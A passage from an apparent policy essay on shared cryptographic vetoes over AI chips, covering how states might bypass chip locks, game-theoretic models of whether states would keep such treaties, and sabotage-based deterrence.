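AI has also found faults in schemes built on sound mathematics. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents search for weaknesses and then reviewed the candidates. Eight published constructions failed at their stated settings or did not do what their designers had claimed. Naskrecki places each failure one level above the scheme's underlying assumption. A shared veto could have similar faults, since the methods for splitting an ML-DSA key among several states are also recent constructions on top of an established standard.

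In October, Birch still judged that AI had made some progress against cryptography, but "not yet where it matters most". That judgement may already be out of date. The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found cryptographic weaknesses. The US National Security Agency had just told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have not said which algorithms are affected or whether an attack would require a quantum computer.

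From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting ECDSA P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key, in the certificates of the authorities that vouch for websites. The published design of Petrie's off-switch also checks ECDSA signatures. A browser maker can drop an algorithm with an update, but Ansari notes that cryptography built into hardware lasts until somebody replaces the hardware. If the weakness turned out to affect ECDSA, chips with only that lock would stay vulnerable for as long as they were in use.

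The replacement algorithms look sounder. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November about the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. One gives new quantum attacks, but they would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the standards' security.

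A FlexHEG device can switch to a new signature algorithm through an update, but it checks that update with the old algorithm. The keyholders must therefore finish the switch before anyone can forge their signatures, because a forger could install its own update.

The keyholders could detect forgery by checking whether they issued every licence that chips report using. This check works only if the chips sign their reports with an algorithm that the forger has not broken.

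### Chips made without locks

The leader could also build new chips without locks. To do this independently, it would need to control the whole supply chain, including ASML's lithography machines and the fast memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea and Micron makes in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or quality.

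No state today has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately keep it divided. The suppliers would then have a second veto that doesn't depend on cryptography. This veto would mainly limit growth, because a country would keep the machines it had already bought.

Estimates of how long independence would take vary widely. Ansari cites Belfield's view that China is years or even decades away, but also an assessment that its newest chips approach recent Western designs. Developing and spreading the locks will take time, and Ansari fears that chip production will become less concentrated over roughly the same period. Once several countries can build their own chips, nobody can ensure that every chip includes a lock. A model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari summarises, suggests that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding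 up the rival's chip industry. A veto might have the same effect if the keyholders used it often.

AI could shorten the work, and the locks would not prevent this, because a chip cannot tell research on lithography from any other permitted job. The saving depends on how much of the delay is thinking and how much is building. Suppose an independent supply chain takes 12 years, of which eight are research and design and four are construction and physical testing. AI that makes the research ten times faster cuts the total to

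8/10 + 4 = 4.8 years

AI that makes it 100 times faster would save only about nine more months. To get below four years, AI would also have to speed up the building and testing, for example by replacing some experiments with simulation. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature and considers a radically simpler one unlikely in the near term.

Other governments would probably notice a new chip supply chain before it was finished. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain infeasible for some years. If dangerous models needed far less computing power, a smaller and simpler plant might be enough. Even then, they expect hidden data centres to become a problem first, since a data centre is smaller than the factory that supplies it.

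A leader with advanced chip plants on its own territory has a quicker option, which is to expel the inspectors and make the next batch of chips without the lock. The other states would know at once, and would have time to respond before the leader had enough unlocked chips for a large run.

### Getting the same model from less computing

Better training methods could let a leader bypass the locks without tampering with them. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

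| Years later | Needed at 3 times less a year | Needed at 60 times less a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

After three years at the slow rate, the run would still take almost as much computation as training GPT-4 did, so a lock on large clusters would remain useful. At the fast rate, 16 H100s could complete the run in about four days, and neither locks nor inspectors could stop everyone who wanted to try. The fast rate may well not last three years, but the keyholders would have to plan without knowing whether it will.

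Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help those who train larger models, so whoever has the most computing power stays ahead and can use stronger AI to defend against weaker AI. They conclude that a treaty only needs to govern the moving frontier. This is a good answer to the worry about small groups catching up, but not to the worry about the leader. A country that discovers better methods and keeps them secret can pull ahead while every run stays under the same limit, and its rivals may have nothing to detect because it has broken no rule.

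The keyholders could lower the limit if they knew they should. Barnett also thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so it is hard to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. But once AI systems can do the research, watching the researchers achieves much less. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can take away a state's knowledge of a method.

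Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, could also let the leader combine unlocked chips from scattered places, or many small clusters that each need no approval. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, a pattern that could help disguise training. Ansari warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by its physical footprint.

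Aarne and Petrie are less worried. They doubt that anybody will train very powerful models on large numbers of home computers, and they think locked chips could themselves detect and block a distributed run. For unlocked chips, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent state might disguise that traffic.

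### Keyholders under attack, and open defiance

The leader could attack the keyholders instead of the chips. It already holds one key, so under a 4-of-5 rule it needs three more signatures and can target the three easiest to compromise of the other four governments. AI that finds flaws in almost any software would help it break into their signing systems. The computers that sign automatically when chips restart are the most exposed because they have to stay online.

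A leader may find it easier to pressure a government into signing than to steal its key. It could offer the government access to its best models, or threaten to cut off the access it has. A signature given under pressure would unlock the chips like any other, though separate signatures would at least show which governments had given in. Requiring every government to sign is the best protection against such pressure, because the leader would also have to win over its main rival.

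A strong enough leader may not bother to hide. It could expel the inspectors, open the chips in public and wait to see what the others do. D is then zero, and the outcome depends entirely on R. Barnett argues that a regime of restraint needs credible deterrence, which in extreme cases might include military force, and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it. But Barnett also expects governments worried enough to restrain their own AI to be worried enough to enforce the rules on others.

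The threat of retaliation could plausibly deter a leader from bypassing or replacing the locks while retaliation would still hurt it. If the leader can already defend itself against anything the other states might do, no response would be fast enough to stop it. The keys are therefore most useful before the leader becomes dominant and of very little use afterwards.

### One-sided failure

Aarne and Petrie raise the case of a state that secretly breaks the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign for its rivals. Those rivals could end up worse off than if there had never been any locks.

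Suppose the United States and China have a million chips each, and every licence needs both countries' signatures. If the United States frees its chips from the locks and stops signing, it has a million working chips and China soon has none. Under a treaty with inspectors but no locks, China could drop its own restraint as soon as it discovered the breach, and both countries would have a million working chips.

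The length of the licences determines how quickly the victim's chips stop. With daily licences they stop the next day, while with 90-day licences they can run for up to three months. Short licences give the keyholders more chances to stop a dangerous run, but they also let a cheat disable a victim's chips sooner.

A treaty could include an emergency release that opens a country's locks after 30 days if all the keyholders except one have signed. This would let a victim of cheating get its chips back, but it would also let the other keyholders override an honest objector's veto with only 30 days' notice.

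Because of this danger, Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than binding rules, as long as it dealt with the risks that led to the treaty. The first state to cheat would gain less, since the others could respond immediately instead of having to break their own locks first. They make an exception if a short breach could bring a decisive advantage. With nearly instant verification, they say, the cheating state might have to gain that advantage within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

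The comparison fits two roughly equal rivals best. A state that is well behind gains much less from being free to race. The figure of hours also assumes that governments act as soon as they learn of a breach. If they take three months to agree on a response, an eight-day training run could finish long before they act. The argument for verification is therefore strong between equals but weaker when one country already has a clear lead, which is the case a shared veto is meant to handle.

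### What the extra time is worth

A sceptic could accept that the locks would work at first but object that they would only delay the leader. Chips get faster, training needs less computing, and other countries learn to make chips. Barnett adds that there are no clear points of no return, so governments may learn that they have passed one only afterwards. The keyholders might keep relying on their veto after B had become shorter than D + R. When the locks failed, the leader could immediately apply methods improved over several years to a large stock of chips.

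Defenders of the veto can answer that the other states need more time before the leader becomes dominant. Aarne and Petrie point out that a lagging state that lets the leader go ahead will have to bargain later from a massive technological and economic disadvantage. It is better off using its military and economic leverage while it still has some. With a few extra years, it could negotiate access to the leader's models, catch up, or strengthen its defences.

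In Fearon's model, delaying a sudden shift in power helps prevent war only if the two sides use the time to make the shift smaller. In the invented example, the rising state's chance of winning a war jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, and the declining state attacks before the jump. If a lock postpones that jump by five years and then fails all at once, the declining state has the same reason to attack in the fifth year.

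A gradual rise is different. With the same discount factor of 0.9 and the same cost of fighting, the declining state has no reason to attack as long as the rising state's chance of winning goes from p to no more than

(p + 0.005) / 0.9

in one period. Starting from 0.5, the chance can rise to 0.56, 0.63, 0.70, 0.79, 0.88 and then 0.9. The increase that causes a war in one step can therefore happen peacefully in six. At that pace the rising state would have to give up nearly the whole stake on the way, but a slower rise would cost it less.

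Keyholders who wanted this result would approve somewhat larger runs each year in return for shared access, instead of blocking every large run for as long as the lock held. They would also care how the lock was likely to fail, because a state that must unlock chips one by one gains its advantage over months, while a firmware flaw shared across chips can produce the sudden jump that makes war attractive.

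## Whether states would join, stay and use the veto fairly

A government will accept foreign keys over its AI chips only if it expects to do better under the treaty than in an open race, and it has reason to stay only while it still expects that. Aarne and Petrie built a small mathematical model of this choice. Its numbers are guesses, but in the model the choice depends heavily on what governments believe about winning the race.

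### When keeping an agreement pays

In the model, two rival powers have agreed to limit AI development. Either can keep the agreement or defect, which means secretly breaking it to get ahead. Once the other side finds out, the agreement collapses and both race. Four quantities describe the choice:

- U(C) is the value of an agreement that both sides keep. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1. It stands for roughly today's balance of power, with the main dangers of AI avoided.
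- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive lead without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, a government values winning twice as highly as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins the race, if no catastrophe happens.

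Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). A defector's chance of winning must then stay below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Value of winning | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 20% | P(doom) = 30% |
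|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 48% |

Every limit in the bottom row is below 50%, so a state would defect even if doing so gave it no head start. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, this happens once winning is worth more than about 2.2.

That is uncomfortably close to the suggested 1.5, which is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie think a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. There is slightly more evidence for the 10% risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie go higher because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than the future the researchers had in mind, and because they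 also count lesser catastrophes.

One of their formulas needs correcting. If the risk is high enough, racing doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this point at 1/U(W), but setting P(W|D) to 1 in their own condition gives

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

For U(W) = 1.5, the risk has to exceed 33%, but the published formula gives 67%. The correct and published formulas agree at U(W) = 2. For U(W) = 4, the correct threshold is 75%, but the published formula gives 25%. The published formula therefore makes an agreement look too fragile between moderately ambitious states and too secure between very ambitious ones.

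Aarne and Petrie don't fully believe this result, because a state sure to win could use part of its lead to slow down and make its AI safer. That would lower the risk enough to make racing worthwhile again. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains two close rivals more than it restrains a leader far ahead.

### What losing is worth

Counting defeat as 0 makes it as bad as a catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie think states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3, the 0.74 limit falls to about 0.68, because a state that defects and loses still gets something. If defeat stays at 0 but a catastrophe is worth −1, the limit rises to 0.81.

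Fearon, whose account of war underlies the case for a veto, doubts that winning would be worth so much. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that advanced AI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A first strike meant to reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's weapons would be too complex to trust without a real test, and the rival could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the winner gains less and the loser keeps more. If winning is valued at 1.2 and defeat at 0.6, the limit rises to 0.85. An agreement would then be easier to keep, but the laggard would also need one less. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief that it provides a decisive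 weapon could be enough to start a war.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) finds that the danger of catastrophe may not slow a race at all. Each developer decides whether to deploy a powerful AI now or let its rival do so. If the AI goes wrong, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it, so the expected damage is the same either way and doesn't affect the choice. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would do 10 in damage to each side. A developer with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 3.75. A developer that expects to lose the whole prize to its rival if it waits would deploy once the prize exceeded 1.25, and that threshold would be the same if the damage were 1,000.

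The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a state holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, while Aarne and Petrie assume an agreement under which nobody does. A shared veto is meant to create the second situation, because one state's refusal also stops its rival. Tan's result therefore casts more doubt on voluntary pauses than on locks.

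### Terms a leader might accept

Joining is harder to arrange than staying because one side starts ahead. With the suggested values, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to a leader with an 80% chance of winning an open race, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 17%, or if concessions raised the value of the agreement above 1.08. Aarne and Petrie say that such a leader might still join on plausible values, but the values in their own example are slightly too low to make it join.

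The laggard could make concessions to the leader and still gain from an agreement. Its chance of winning is 20%, so it expects only 0.27 from racing, compared with 1 from an agreement. It might offer better terms of trade, or let the leader train somewhat larger models than anyone else.

The state leading in AI would probably propose a different bargain. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a balance-of-power guarantee, under which no state gets far ahead in AI, from a sovereignty guarantee, under which the leader may get ahead but promises not to threaten other states' security. For example, the leader might promise not to build missile defences that would make the others' nuclear weapons useless. Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since they keep most of the gains. But other states would find it very hard to check that nobody was working on an unforeseen weapon, and a veto over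 large training runs does not help much with that.

The leader in an AI race would give up less by pausing for safety than by accepting an equal balance of power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who can each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause to make their AI safe. A mutual pause preserves the leader's advantage, so it still expects to win later. Suppose its chance of winning is 80%, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure how to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1). By the paper's formulas, the leader prefers a mutual pause even if a catastrophe is only 4% as bad as winning is good. The laggard prefers it only if a catastrophe is more than three times as bad as winning is good, because a pause leaves it likely to lose.

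Which states need persuading depends on what the veto is for. If keyholders refuse only dangerous runs, the leading state gives up little, but a state that is behind may think it has gained little. If they also refuse runs that would put one country too far ahead, the leading state gives up most of what it hoped to win.

Sharing the benefits of winning can persuade the state that is behind to join an agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the state that is behind accepts a pause once a catastrophe is 1.9 times as bad as winning is good. But in Aarne and Petrie's model, giving the loser a payoff of 0.3 made defection more tempting, because a state could collect it only after a race. A promised share supports an agreement best if a state loses it by defecting.

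Joining would also reveal some of the leader's secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are so alike that monitoring one exposes the other, which makes ordinary arms control poorly suited to AI. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that would separate civilian from military AI, such as distinct hardware. Keyholders could then examine a civilian training run without learning as much about a rival's armed forces.

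### Binding locks or verification

The model can quantify the case for verification without locks, which Aarne and Petrie prefer. If the victim of a breach can start racing at once, as it could without locks, the defector's chance of winning stays near 50%. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.68, well below the 1 from staying. But if a state has secretly broken its own locks while its rival's still work, and this gives it a 90% chance, defecting is worth 1.22. Locks therefore give a state fewer chances to defect than verification does, but make defecting more rewarding when it is possible.

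A drawback of verification is that it leaves every country with a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could all turn those chips to forbidden work immediately, and Aarne and Petrie warn that the resulting race could be extremely rapid and dangerous. In their model, this danger makes the agreement more stable. If a sudden race raised P(doom) to 30%, a country would need a 95% chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. But governments can misjudge the risk or leave an agreement over a false alarm, and the unrestricted chips would then make the collapse worse.

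Some invented figures illustrate which states should worry about which kind of failure. Suppose a verified agreement between equal rivals collapses and the sudden race that follows carries a 30% risk. Each rival then has an expected payoff of 0.53. If one of them breaks its locks instead, and the risk is 10%, the cheat's expected payoff is 1.22 and the victim's is 0.14. The average, 0.68, is higher than 0.53, but a government that fears being the victim would still choose verification. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning an open race has less reason to, because its expected payoff would be 0.21 if a verified agreement collapsed.

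Locks also protect an agreement against a change of government. Roussel and colleagues point out that a state is not a single player, and that the United States elects a president every four years. If a new president valued winning at 2.5 instead of 1.5, even an equal race would be worth 1.13, and the United States would leave a verified agreement. Working locks would hold the country to the terms the previous president accepted.

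Either kind of agreement has to survive minor violations. Aarne and Petrie expect recovery to be possible if the violator has not gained too much, though finding one secret data centre would make everyone suspect there were more. The violator could win back trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. This would be harder for a state that had found a flaw in every lock, because nobody could be sure it had stopped using the flaw.

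Verification is not ready to replace a shared veto, however. Ansari finds that a treaty among states would depend most on the least mature mechanisms, which include both multi-party control and proofs of what a training run did.

### Signatures as bargaining power

A veto gives states new coercive power, because a lagging state can refuse to sign until the others agree to slow down or give it access to the finished model. Petrie and colleagues observe that devices built only for verification add no such power.

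Locked chips could make such access more dependable. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the leader would load the model onto the other country's chips, which would keep anyone from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The recipient could use the model in private, and the leader could not take it back. The leader might even charge a market price. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a similar exchange, in which states get subsidised access to the best models in return for agreeing not to develop frontier models themselves.

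Tan's model gives a further reason to share the gains. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but to provoke a sprint near the end, when the side that is behind sees that its rival is almost ready. In the example with a prize and a catastrophe, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would make both sides wait until deployment was worth the risk for the two combined.

But a state that can trade its signature can also use it for extortion. Suppose the leader joins on terms worth 1.1, slightly better than the 1.08 it expected from racing. Once its chips carry locks, it would have to break the locks or make new chips before it could race again. If that lowers its chance of winning to 50%, leaving is worth only 0.68. The other keyholders could then refuse every large run until the leader accepted terms worth barely more than 0.68.

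Here the commitment problem is reversed, because the laggards cannot credibly promise not to exploit the leader later. A leader that foresees this will demand much better terms at the start or stay out. The leader would also hold a key and could refuse to approve the others' runs, but they would lose less if they had few large runs planned.

A treaty could fix in advance what the leader owes for each approval. States would then argue over whether a refusal was honest, which the chips cannot check. Aarne and Petrie want the agreement limited explicitly to genuine threats to international security. That would stop a state from withholding its signature over an unrelated matter such as a fishing dispute, but not from demanding the leader's technology, because a lagging state could truthfully call falling behind such a threat. Some would welcome this pressure as a way to spread the benefits of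 AI more fairly. The leader would call it blackmail, and the treaty would need an agreed measure of how much sharing is enough.

### When the veto is sabotage

States already have a cruder way to stop a rival's training run, which is to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the others through AI. They might start by covertly interfering with training and go as far as attacking data centres. Because every state expects this, none makes such a bid. Unlike in mutual assured destruction, rivals would strike before the AI is finished rather than retaliate afterwards.

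Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A rival may be unable to see the work, or may destroy a data centre while training continues elsewhere. The rival also risks retaliation, since American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

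Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI research carried out entirely by AI is a usable red line. They say that, in most projections, such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They add that vague threats can also deter, and that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal.

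The reply is stronger on red lines than on the attack itself. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with near paranoia.

A shared veto avoids several of the problems with sabotage. The treaty sets the red line in advance, for instance as a number of FLOP. Withholding a signature destroys nothing, and a keyholder that has misjudged a run can sign the next day. But unlike sabotage, the veto requires the leading state's consent.

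The threat of sabotage could therefore persuade a leader to accept the keys. In the earlier example, the leader expected 1.08 from racing. A 7.5% chance of an attack as damaging as a catastrophe would reduce that to 1.00, no better than the agreement. The threat doesn't have to be very credible to change the decision of a leader who is nearly willing to join. But if winning is worth 2, the chance of such an attack would have to exceed 30% for the leader to prefer the agreement.

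Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to verification and enforceable agreements, since governments will not build the systems these require without a strong reason. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American government that negotiated under such a threat might appear to be giving in to blackmail. It could instead harden its data centres and threaten massive retaliation.

Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies and AI industries more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over an all-out race. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains control over the rest. A veto is less necessary if that is right, but if it is wrong, Mazarr's policy would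 make a veto harder to introduce later, because it includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities that inspectors would then have to find.

The threat of sabotage may also not last. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) expect better hardware and training methods to make any such deterrence temporary, and note that it works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. Lagging states that want to trade the threat of sabotage for keys would have to do so while frontier training still takes place in large data centres they can find and disable.
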